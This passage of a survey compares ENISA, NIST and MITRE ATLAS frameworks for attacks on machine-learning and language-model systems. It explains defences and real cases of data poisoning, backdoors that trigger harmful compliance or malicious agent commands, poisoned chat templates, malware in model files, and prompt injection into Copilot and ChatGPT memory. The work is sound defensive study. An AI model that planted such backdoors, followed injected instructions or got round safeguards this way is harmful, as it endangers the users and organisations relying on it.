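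In a footnote to the lifecycle, ENISA also assumes that an AI system's data sources are already secure. This is a big assumption when developers collect data from websites they do not control, and it is hard to reconcile with ENISA's entry on compromised data brokers.

### From 74 threats to six: the 2021 report

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) is narrower and more practical. ENISA wrote it to help project teams identify threats to their machine-learning algorithms and choose defences. ENISA reviewed more than 200 documents, about half of them on security, and consulted its working group again. The report leaves out threats to the supporting infrastructure, such as floods and network outages.

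This reduced the list to six main threats:

- evasion
- "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker learns about a model or its training data by querying it
- poisoning
- disclosure of a model or its data
- compromise of a component, such as a software library
- failure or malfunction of the application

There are also seven sub-threats. Human error is still on the list, as a kind of failure.

The 2021 report also identifies vulnerabilities, a step ENISA had mostly left out in 2020. ENISA uses the word here for general weaknesses, whereas a CVE record describes a flaw in a particular product. The vulnerabilities it lists for poisoning include using unvetted data, poor access control, and having no way to detect poisoned examples.

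ENISA then lists 37 security controls, or defensive measures. Eleven are organisational, ten are technical measures that would suit most software, and 16 are specific to machine learning. A team worried about poisoning could check whether it can trust the sources of its data and labels, then remove suspicious examples before training. Before releasing the model, the team could test for a backdoor by altering the model's inputs and checking how much the predictions vary. An input that contains a backdoor's trigger tends to get the same prediction however much the tester alters the rest of it.

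Some controls work against only one form of a threat. Adding more training data dilutes poisoned data that is meant to make a model worse in general, but is less suited to stopping a backdoor. Other controls have drawbacks. A model whose decisions are easy to understand may also be easier to fool, and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one person, can greatly reduce the model's performance. ENISA acknowledges that nobody had validated the machine-learning controls in depth, so its tables help readers find a control for a threat but don't show that the control will work.

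### Assets that the 2020 list did not foresee

ENISA described asset mapping as an ongoing task that would take time to mature. Language models and agents have since brought several new assets into common use. Tool permissions and retrieval databases roughly match entries on the 2020 list. Agent memory and system prompts fit the list's existing categories but match none of its entries, and agent identities don't really fit any category or entry.

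**Tool permissions** determine which tools an agent can use and what it can do with them. ENISA's list of assets includes access control lists, which are tables of who may read, change or run what, and its description covers "things" as well as people. ENISA also describes a threat in which a member of one group gains unintended rights because someone has added that group to others. An agent could easily acquire excessive permissions this way. However, ENISA had in mind users and sensors that supply data, and it places access control lists only in the ingestion phase.

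**Retrieval databases** hold documents that a language model looks up before it answers. ENISA lists database software and data indexes, which make a dataset quick to search. The threats it lists for indexes include corruption and timing attacks, in which an attacker infers hidden entries from how long a search takes. ENISA places these assets in the early data phases, but a malicious document in a retrieval database does its damage when the finished system reads it, which may be long after training.

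**Agent memory** is information that an agent saves for later use. It is data, but none of ENISA's ten data assets describes it. ENISA's definition of data poisoning covers only training and validation sets, so it excludes false memories planted by an attacker, even though these can affect the system in much the same way.

Retrieval databases and agent memory both fit poorly into ENISA's asset list because none of its ten data assets appears in the deployment or maintenance phases. ENISA advised companies to monitor the inputs to a deployed model, but the data assets it lists are mainly those used to build one.

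**System prompts** are standing instructions from a developer to a language model, such as to discuss only the company's products. They are a little like hyper-parameters, the settings that people choose because a model cannot learn them, but hyper-parameters control training. They also resemble the written requirements that ENISA lists under artefacts, but developers read requirements before building a system, while the model processes the system prompt whenever it answers. Filing system prompts under artefacts wouldn't help much, because the threat ENISA lists for requirements is poor planning, which is very different from an attacker extracting a system prompt or getting the model to ignore it.

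**Agent identities** are the accounts and credentials by which other systems recognise an agent. An attacker who steals them can act as the agent. All eight of ENISA's actors are people or organisations. ENISA has no entry for an agent's account, though the account could appear as a line in an access control list. The 2021 controls do include identity management, which a company could extend to agents.

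The six categories have therefore lasted better than the assets listed under them. ENISA could add the missing assets fairly easily, but the lifecycle would need more work, because a running agent keeps taking in new data and instructions, while the 2020 model places most of that intake before deployment.

### What an asset inventory is good for

An asset inventory helps a company manage risk. According to ISO 27005, a widely used international standard that ENISA cites, a risk arises when a threat exploits a vulnerability of an asset and harms the organisation. A company will struggle to assess its risks without knowing what its assets are. An inventory also helps it give each asset an owner, who is responsible for protecting it. One of the 2021 controls is to include machine-learning applications in the company's ordinary asset management, so that their assets are recorded, their owners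 identified and their information classified.

Speed is another reason to keep an asset inventory. In a July note on AI that can find and exploit software flaws, ENISA (2026) warns that the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation may have fallen to hours or even minutes. A company that has to search for every copy of a faulty component will probably not find them all in time. The note quotes advice from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre to review asset inventories now.

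Starting with assets can also reveal threats that a catalogue of known attacks would miss, because analysts consider assets that nobody has attacked yet. But they may overlook threats to assets that the inventory omits. For example, a company that relied on ENISA's 72 assets might never ask what would happen if someone altered its agent's memory.

An inventory's main weakness is that it does not show how an attack unfolds. In the Postmark case, an analyst could list the tool under ENISA's "environment and tools" category and the emails under "data". The relevant threats would include a compromised component and data theft. But these entries would not show that the malicious code came in an update, so a check at installation would have missed it. ENISA does map threats to phases of the system's lifecycle, but an attacker may go through several steps within one phase.

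The 2020 list also gives little help with setting priorities. ENISA left the likelihood and impact of each threat to future studies of particular sectors, so the list gives an earthquake the same weight as a poisoned dataset. A small company could work through the combinations of assets and threats for a long time without learning which ones matter. It would probably do better to make a short inventory, identify the few assets whose loss would do the most harm, and use ATLAS to see how an attacker might reach them.

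### What has happened to the 2020 report since

ENISA does not appear to have published a revised edition of its 2020 report, and its later work mostly adds to it. In *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023), a report for ENISA, Polemi and Praça, both former members of the 2020 working group, treat an AI system as a set of assets within an organisation's ordinary computer infrastructure. They recommend securing that infrastructure first, then adding measures for AI and for the particular sector. They acknowledge that the 2020 and 2021 reports do not fully cover the supply chain, the associated infrastructure or the whole lifecycle from concept to decommissioning.

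ENISA has also begun the sector studies it called for in 2020. The European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity* page lists two, on medical imaging and forecasting electricity demand.

The 2020 report still has some influence. Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI*, use its division of the subject into securing AI, using AI for security, and malicious uses of AI. They wrote as members of ENISA's advisory group, whose opinions are not the agency's official position. They mention prompt injection, which is not among the 74 threats, and stress the importance of standard terms and taxonomies in the EU, but they give no new list of assets. ENISA's July 2026 note doesn't either, since it is mainly about how AI speeds up attacks on software of all kinds. Anyone who uses the 2020 list today therefore has to add the assets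 of language models and agents.

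## Attacker goals, access and knowledge: the NIST taxonomy

ENISA sorts threats by their cause and by what they damage. NIST's taxonomy concentrates on what attackers want, which parts of the system they can control, and how much they know about it. A company's risk depends on these details. For example, an attack that requires the model's weights is less of a risk to a company that keeps them secret than to one that publishes them.

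NIST published the latest final edition, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025. Apostol Vassilev of NIST wrote it with Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST. Machine-learning researchers and security staff often use different terms, and Vassilev and colleagues want to give them a common language that later standards and guides can build on. They cover the most widely studied and currently effective attacks rather than the whole literature, which grew by more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Their guidance is voluntary.

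NIST began the project jointly with MITRE. The first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), had five authors, four of whom worked at MITRE. NIST replaced that draft in March 2023 with an early version of the present taxonomy.

### How a taxonomy differs from a knowledge base

A taxonomy sorts attacks into named classes. A knowledge base such as ATLAS also has classes, but its maintainers keep a record for each method and add evidence as it arrives. After Koi reported the Postmark tool, MITRE could cite the report in its technique records. NIST had no such record to update. NIST might mention the attack in its next edition, but if the attack fits an existing class, the taxonomy stays the same.

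NIST's document discusses defences and some real attacks, so it has part of what a knowledge base offers. But Vassilev and colleagues take several of their cases from ATLAS, including the attack on ProofPoint's email filter. ATLAS is the better place to start for finding out whether anyone has carried out an attack. The NIST document is more useful for checking exactly what a term means or what a researcher has assumed about the attacker.

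### Type of system and stage of learning

The taxonomy has separate parts for predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does. Generative AI produces content such as text or images. The split is imperfect because people also use generative models for predictive jobs, as with the recruiter's chatbot that scores CVs. The chatbot belongs with generative AI because its weakness, following instructions hidden in a document, comes from the kind of model it uses.

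Vassilev and colleagues then classify attacks by whether they happen during training or deployment. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion and most privacy attacks happen during deployment. Since companies often fine-tune a generative model that someone else trained, an attacker can also publish a poisoned model and wait for others to build on it.

NIST's definition of poisoning, like ENISA's, excludes false memories planted in a running agent, because it covers only attacks during training.

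### What the attacker wants

Three of NIST's objectives closely follow the traditional properties that ENISA uses. An availability attack stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. One example is an "energy-latency" attack, which uses inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process. An integrity attack makes the system produce output that suits the attacker. A privacy attack reveals restricted information.

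The NIST taxonomy uses "privacy" instead of the usual term, "confidentiality", because researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to say "privacy". The term covers a company's secrets as well as people's personal details, so extracting a model's weights counts as a privacy compromise even if it reveals nothing about any person.

The fourth objective, misuse, applies only to generative AI. The attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system, for instance to obtain instructions that could help them hurt someone. The victim may have no connection with the system. Vassilev and colleagues do not classify misuse by the harm the attacker intends, because similar methods often get around different kinds of restrictions.

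### What the attacker can control

NIST lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI and four for attacks on generative AI, with three in common:

| Capability | Type of AI | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Both | The attacker can add or change training examples |
| Model control | Both | The attacker can change the model's parameters |
| Query access | Both | The attacker can send inputs and see the outputs |
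| Testing data control | Predictive | The attacker can alter the inputs that a deployed model receives |
| Source code control | Predictive | The attacker can change the learning algorithm or a software library it uses |
| Label limit | Predictive | The attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels |
| Resource control | Generative | The attacker can change documents or web pages that the model will read while running |

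Label limit is really a restriction on attackers, who cannot choose how training data is labeled. For example, anyone can submit a file to some of the services that collect malware samples, but antivirus programs decide whether to label it malicious. To mislead a malware detector that learns from these samples, an attacker has to find a file that will do so even when it is labeled correctly.

Model control can be easy to get, because some developers publish their models' weights and others sell a service that lets customers fine-tune a model. With either, a user can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

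### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and may, for instance, know the model's design but not its parameters.

NIST treats knowledge and capability separately, whereas ATLAS combines them in its technique for full access to a model. The distinction is useful because an attacker who downloads a public model knows its weights but cannot change the copy that a bank is running.

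Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers study white-box attacks because they are the worst case. A defence that holds against someone who knows all about it will probably hold against someone who knows less. Black-box attackers can still be effective. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. An attacker can also practise on a proxy model first, as the researchers who attacked ProofPoint's filter did.

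Many real attackers may not need the mathematical methods that fill the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, which judged pages partly by their appearance. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had used none of these methods, only simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. However, the study covered only one product, and its sample would have excluded any attack good enough to make the detector confident in the wrong answer.

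### The identifiers

The 2025 edition gives each class of attack an identifier that starts with "NISTAML". Two digits indicate a broad group: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse and .05 for the supply chain. Three digits indicate a particular attack, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion or NISTAML.033 for membership inference.

The digits in a NISTAML identifier do not reliably show what the attacker wants. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, which looks like an availability attack, but the index also lists it under integrity and privacy. Model poisoning is .011 if it damages availability, .026 if it damages integrity and .051 if it comes through a supplier. Four of the five groups are defined by the attacker's objective, but the supply chain group is defined by how the attack arrives. An analyst who records an identifier should therefore record the objective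 too.

In June 2025, NIST posted a notice that Vassilev and colleagues' report has an error on the page where the index begins. NIST plans to correct it in a later version.

### Three attacks classed in full

Three attacks mentioned earlier show how the dimensions work: a road sign altered to fool a classifier, the backdoored surveillance camera that ENISA describes, and the CV with a hidden sentence.

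| Dimension | Altered road sign | Camera with a backdoor | CV with a hidden sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Predictive | Predictive | Generative |
| Stage | Deployment | Training, then deployment | Deployment |
| Objective | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
| Capability | Testing data control | Training data control and testing data control | Resource control |
| Knowledge | White-box | Black-box may be enough | Black-box may be enough |
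| Identifier | NISTAML.022 | NISTAML.023 | NISTAML.015 |

**The road sign.** Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to mislead a classifier. In the basic white-box version of such an attack, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ to a picture *x* such that

*f*(*x* + δ) = *t*

where *f* is the classifier and *t* is the wrong label the attacker wants. This is roughly the reverse of training, because the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the picture. Stickers are harder to design than changes to a digital image because they have to work from different distances and angles and in different light. If the attacker could only query the model, the attack would have a different identifier, NISTAML.025, for black-box evasion.

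In the camera example, the attacker has to plant the pattern in the training data and later wear it in front of the camera. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. If the attacker couldn't choose the labels, this would be a clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021), which typically takes more poisoned examples. The taxonomy does not assign backdoors a level of knowledge. In this simple version, the attacker may need to know only that the developer will use the pictures.

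A candidate who hides a sentence in a CV controls the document and needs to know little more than that a model will read it. The attacker's objective depends on what the sentence says. A demand for a high score attacks integrity, while a sentence that made the model reveal other candidates' details would attack privacy, though the identifier would be the same for both.

All three attacks damage integrity, so the attacker's objective does little to distinguish them. Classifying them by the attacker's capability distinguishes them much better and is also more useful to a defender, who can then check who is able to put objects in front of the camera, who can add to the training set, and whose documents the model reads.

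### Where one attack falls into two classes

Some of the attack categories are easy to tell apart. Direct prompt injection comes from the system's main user, who has query access, while indirect prompt injection comes from someone else. Evasion and poisoning are also easy to distinguish if a company trains a model once and never updates it.

Training-time and deployment-time attacks are harder to distinguish if the model keeps learning. In 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay and updated it in real time from its conversations. Users corrupted it so badly that Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. Their messages were both ordinary inputs to a deployed system and its training data. Vassilev and colleagues class this as poisoning, which seems right because the messages changed how Tay treated other people.

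An attack can also use the methods of one class to pursue the goal of another. In property inference, an attacker tries to learn something about a training set as a whole, such as the proportion of people in it with a sensitive characteristic. Researchers have found that this works better if the attacker first poisons the data. This combined attack is a privacy attack that requires training data control, but NIST's diagram of attacks on predictive AI connects privacy only with query access.

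Similarly, an attacker who poisons the human feedback used to train a generative AI model can plant a secret word that later makes the model comply with any request it would normally refuse. The attack uses a backdoor, but its goal is misuse. The index lists only prompt injection under misuse, though the diagram of attacks on generative AI also includes backdoor poisoning there.

Such overlaps are hard to avoid because the dimensions are separate, and an attack can combine their values in almost any way. They cause trouble mainly when someone reduces an attack's classification to a single identifier. Two analysts might then choose different identifiers for the same attack even though they agree about everything that happened.

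### What changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions

The January 2024 edition, confusingly numbered E2023, already separated predictive from generative AI and used much the same dimensions. The contents of Vassilev and colleagues' two editions differ in several ways:

| Topic | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | No index of attacks | An index with NISTAML identifiers |
| Prompts from the user | "Direct prompt injection" | "Direct prompting attacks", with direct prompt injection as one kind |
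| Abuse and misuse | "Abuse violations", a heading under indirect prompt injection | "Misuse enablement", an objective in its own right |
| Supply chain | Unsafe loading of model files, and poisoning | Data poisoning and model poisoning |
| Real attacks | No separate sections | Sections on real cases of evasion and poisoning |
| Agents | No separate section | A section of less than a page |

The greater prominence of misuse reflects a change in AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues explain that developers had increasingly added safeguards against harmful use, which gave attackers something new to defeat. The arrival of Davies and Hamin, from the two governments' AI institutes, may also have influenced the emphasis.

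Other changes are less informative about attackers. The later edition drops the section on malicious model files, which are still dangerous but are a conventional software problem and so fall outside the taxonomy's scope. It also adds sections on real attacks, but the earlier edition could have included the examples they cover, which are the 2016 attack on Tay and more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's identity checks in the second half of 2020.

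The section on agents is short, but its length is probably also a poor measure of the risk. A taxonomy built on published research tends to cover new kinds of systems late, because someone has to attack them and write up the results first.

### The limits of known defences

Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly published defences against evasion that others soon broke. One team got around ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another defeated 13 defences.

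Three approaches have lasted better, but each has a cost:

- Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. It is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Randomised smoothing gives the model many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This can guarantee that no sufficiently small change will alter the answer, but typically only for some inputs.
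- Formal verification proves mathematically that a model resists certain changes. It takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to large models.

Poisoning that ruins a model's general performance is fairly easy to notice because the model does badly in ordinary tests. A backdoor is much harder to find. Many detection methods assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern, but attackers can use triggers that move or vary. More fundamentally, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. For example, if a camera's model labels people in a certain outfit as police officers, it might have learned to do so because of sabotage or because the outfit is the police uniform. In generative models, researchers have found backdoors that survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

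Privacy defences have a firmer mathematical basis. In the original form of differential privacy, the probability of any training result with a particular record included is at most *e*^ε times the probability without it. The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by at most about 11%, so an attacker learns very little about that record.

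But small values tend to make models less accurate, so organisations often choose large ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US census, which used ε = 19.61. Under the original definition, that would allow a ratio of over 300 million, which is almost no guarantee. The formula describes the worst case, so actual protection may be much better. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also testing a model with privacy attacks, for example by planting distinctive records in the training data and checking whether they show up in its output.

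Differential privacy protects the data, not the model, so it does not prevent model extraction. Owners can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but a determined attacker with enough resources can get around these measures.

Part of the advice for generative AI is to assume that some attacks will succeed. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application around it to limit the damage from malicious output. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports a similar approach, in which organisations continuously monitor and update the security of their AI systems. The proof extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some statements impossible to prove or disprove.

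### The 2026 draft

On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, and invited comments until 18 December. All of the 2025 authors except Anderson worked on it. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents and defences against them, and the draft indexes these attacks separately. The 2025 report, published less than two years earlier, covered agents in less than a page.

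The draft by Vassilev and colleagues also replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence (SI)". It seems to cover the same kind of systems as the 2025 edition, because the two summaries are almost identical apart from the new term. But readers could easily think the draft is about future systems, since superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people. Anyone searching for NIST's work on AI attacks will now need to try both terms.

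Two companion documents cover matters outside the taxonomy. The preliminary draft of NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is about managing the risks and follows the structure of the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people about how to handle attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse or malfunction. It lists sharing incident information as an area for further work but does not announce a public record of incidents.

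## Lifecycle phases: where an attack enters and where it takes effect

People use the word "stage" for both the attacker's progress, from finding a target to doing damage, and the developer's progress, from planning a system to running it. These two sequences can be far apart in time. An attacker may prepare poisoned web pages before a developer has collected any data, and a system may run for years before anyone attacks it.

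ATLAS arranges its techniques by the attacker's progress, through tactics. The developer's progress appears only in the mitigations, each of which MITRE tags with one or more of six lifecycle phases:

| Phase | Roughly what happens | Mitigations with this tag |
|---|---|---|
| Business and Data Understanding | The company decides what the system is for and what data it needs | 13 |
| Data Preparation | Developers collect, clean and label the data | 14 |
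| AI Model Engineering | Developers build, train or adapt the model | 16 |
| AI Model Evaluation | Developers test the model | 11 |
| Deployment | People and other programs use the system | 26 |
| Monitoring and Maintenance | Staff watch the running system and update it | 13 |

ENISA's 12 phases, AVID's lifecycle codes and a lifecycle review for the UK government also follow the developer.

ATLAS does not tag techniques or case studies by phase. A reader can try to infer a technique's phase from the tags on its mitigations, but this often fails. For example, the mitigations for Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) include limiting the release of datasets, controlling access to stored data, removing poisoned examples and testing the finished model, which together have all six phase tags.

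### Why most mitigations are tagged Deployment

The Deployment tag is on 26 of the 37 mitigations. Ten mitigations have only one tag, and for eight of those it is Deployment. These figures count the defences that MITRE has written down, so they do not show that most attacks happen during deployment. They also depend on how finely MITRE divides its advice. For example, MITRE has separate mitigations for the permissions of privileged agents, of agents that act for a single user, and of the tools that agents share. Merging these three records would lower the Deployment count by two without reducing protection.

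Much of Deployment's lead is recent. MITRE has added 11 mitigations since late October 2025, all with the Deployment tag, and eight of them are specifically about agents. Of the 26 older mitigations, 15 have the Deployment tag and 13 have the AI Model Engineering tag.

A defence can also belong to a different phase from the attack it addresses. Code signing lets a user check that nobody has altered a file since its publisher signed it. MITRE tags it only for Deployment but links it to tampering with a model's weights, which an attacker could do long before anyone deploys the model.

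### An attack and a defence for each phase

Since ATLAS does not assign attacks to phases, the assignments below are a matter of judgement.

Information a company reveals during the Business and Data Understanding phase can help an attacker later. In one exercise, researchers identified the datasets and model architectures behind commercial translation services, gathered similar ones, and trained an imitation model on the services' translations. Inputs that caused errors in the imitation also caused errors in the real services, which dropped sentences or produced vulgar ones. MITRE's advice to limit the public release of technical information (AML.M0000) is the only mitigation tagged for this phase alone.

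The poisoning of web-scale datasets (AML.CS0025) is an attack on Data Preparation. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer who uses one downloads the content again. In work first released in 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and elsewhere pointed out that a developer may therefore receive something different from what the list's compiler saw. They called an attack that exploits this difference a "split-view" attack. They found addresses on expired domains and bought some of those domains. For ten popular datasets, enough domains were for sale to make an attack possible. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, for about $60.

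The researchers only counted requests to the domains they had bought, without replacing any content. The requests showed that people were still downloading the datasets. One recorded defence is to check each file's cryptographic checksum, a short value calculated from its contents (AML.M0014). If whoever compiled a list publishes checksums, a developer can reject any file that has changed. The check would also reject a picture that a website had harmlessly resized, so a developer who enforces it loses some good data.

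Developers in the AI Model Engineering phase often start from a model that someone else trained, and its file may contain malicious code. The security company ReversingLabs found two models containing malware on Hugging Face, a public model repository (AML.CS0031). The models were stored as "pickle" files, which can run code when loaded, and loading one gave the attacker control of the victim's computer. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, but its scanner had to read a whole file to assess it. These files were corrupt, apparently on purpose, so the scan failed. When someone loaded one, the malicious code ran before the loading failed.

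Hugging Face removed the models and changed its scanner. MITRE now says in its mitigation on scanning (AML.M0016) that scanners should be able to handle files they cannot fully load. It also warns that other malicious pickle files may still get past scanners, which is a good reason to use the safer formats that NVIDIA recommends.

AI Model Evaluation is mainly a phase where developers may miss an attack. In one exercise, researchers took models out of Android apps and added a component that detected a visual trigger. When the trigger appeared, the component replaced the model's answer with one the researchers had chosen. A tester who used only ordinary pictures would probably have found nothing wrong. MITRE recommends testing models for backdoor triggers (AML.M0008), but a tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it.

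Poisoned chat templates (AML.CS0064) take effect in Deployment. A chat template is a set of rules for turning a conversation into the single piece of text that a language model reads. Some model files include a template along with the weights. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe altered the template so that it added an attacker's instructions whenever a chosen phrase or situation came up. The attack worked on 18 models from seven families. It could change a model's answers, send out private data and insert the attacker's code into software the model wrote.

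The attack left the weights unchanged, so comparing them with the original model's would not reveal it. Code signing (AML.M0013) could help if the signature covers the whole file, including the template, but it would not protect a user who trusted the wrong publisher.

For Monitoring and Maintenance, ATLAS has an incident involving VirusTotal, a service for sharing malware samples. The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program to generate many variants of a single file, then submitted them within a short time. Some variants could not run but still counted as members of the family. A malware detector that regularly retrains on such samples could learn from many junk files. MITRE advises developers to clean the data repeatedly if a model keeps learning (AML.M0007) and to watch for shifts in the data, which is roughly how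 McAfee found the problem.

### Entry, effect and detection

An attack can enter a system in one phase, take effect in another and be discovered in a third. The table shows this for the web-scale datasets, the malicious model files and the chat templates.

| Case | Phase of entry | Phase of effect | Where someone could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-scale datasets (AML.CS0025) | Data Preparation, when a developer downloads the replaced content | Deployment, when people rely on the model's answers | Data Preparation, if the developer verifies checksums; otherwise perhaps never |
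| Malicious model files (AML.CS0031) | AI Model Engineering, when a developer downloads the file | AI Model Engineering, as soon as the file loads | In the repository, before any developer downloads the file |
| Poisoned chat templates (AML.CS0064) | AI Model Engineering, when a team adopts the model | Deployment, when the trigger appears | AI Model Evaluation, if someone reads the template; otherwise Monitoring and Maintenance, from strange answers or tool use |

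The time between entry and effect matters to a defender. A malicious pickle file does its damage within moments of loading, so only a check before loading is much use. Poisoned training data may do nothing for months, which gives the developer more chances to find it. But the evidence may disappear in the meantime, because the attacker can put the original content back on the website. A developer who keeps a history of each dataset's sources and changes, as MITRE recommends (AML.M0025), is more likely to find out what happened.

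Repair also gets harder as the attack moves through the lifecycle. A developer can easily delete a bad image before training, but may have to retrain the model once it has learned from the image. An altered chat template is an exception, because a team that finds it can replace the template and keep the model.

Another complication is that the six phases describe the work of one organisation, while all three cases involve several. Scanning uploads is part of Hugging Face's everyday service, but for a developer who later downloads a model, the same scan protects the engineering phase. MITRE's scanning mitigation covers both, but its tags, Data Preparation and AI Model Engineering, fit the developer's work better than Hugging Face's.

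### How many poisoned documents are enough

According to MITRE's record of the split-view attack, poisoning as little as 0.01% of the data can be enough for the attack to succeed. Earlier researchers studying language models also tended to assume that an attacker controls a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This assumption makes large models look safer than small ones, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to plant more text. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

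Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable degradation.

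The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack stayed just as effective despite this roughly twentyfold drop, possibly because larger models learn from fewer examples.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

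The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than the leading ones, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

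Hu, Hu and colleagues fill part of this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

When 0.1% of the original data was poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might well type in an ordinary request. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. Both rates rose with model size.

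The attack was much weaker with only 2,500 poisoned documents. With the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. These documents were shorter than those in the 2025 study, so the total amount of poisoned text was similar, at about 500,000 tokens compared with 420,000. The difference in results suggests that the amount of poison an attacker needs depends heavily on the behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows, so a catalogue probably can't give a single number for all poisoning.

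The experiment by Hu and colleagues also shows how far apart an attack's entry, effect and detection can be. The poison entered with the web text, but the models rarely showed the behaviour until fine-tuning taught them the format of a conversation. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one scored 58.3%. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run than to rely on finding every poisoned document.

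An attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that a comment planted on a public web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data after collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the data would have to post on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this.

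These results cast doubt on any catalogue entry that assumes an attacker must control a large share of the data to poison a model. An entry would be more useful if it gave the number of poisoned documents, the behaviour they produced and whether the effect survived later training. The results also support ENISA's caution about relying on extra clean data to stop a backdoor. Filtering helps only if it is very thorough, because an attacker can offset a filter that removes nine out of ten poisoned documents by planting ten times as many.

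### Systems that keep taking in data

The six phases suit a model that a company trains once, tests and then releases. They are a poor fit for Microsoft's chatbot Tay because it kept learning from its users. According to MITRE, the users who corrupted Tay coordinated their messages and used a "repeat after me" command. The attack both entered and took effect in Deployment and, in a sense, in Data Preparation too.

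Attackers can manipulate systems that look up documents without interfering with their training. In August 2024, the security company Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that indexed incoming emails even if nobody had opened them. The researchers sent an email containing false bank details for a supplier. An employee who later asked Copilot for the supplier's details could receive the attacker's account number, with a reference that made it look reliable. A large database gives little protection, because the system picks out the few documents that best match the question. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites the PoisonedRAG attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per question.

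Stored memories can extend an attack over many conversations. Researchers at the security company Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT (AML.CS0066). When the user asked for help with the inbox, ChatGPT read the email and saved instructions in its memory to record sensitive information from future conversations and look for further instructions from the attacker. The email, the false memory and the later theft could be weeks apart, but all belong to the Deployment phase.

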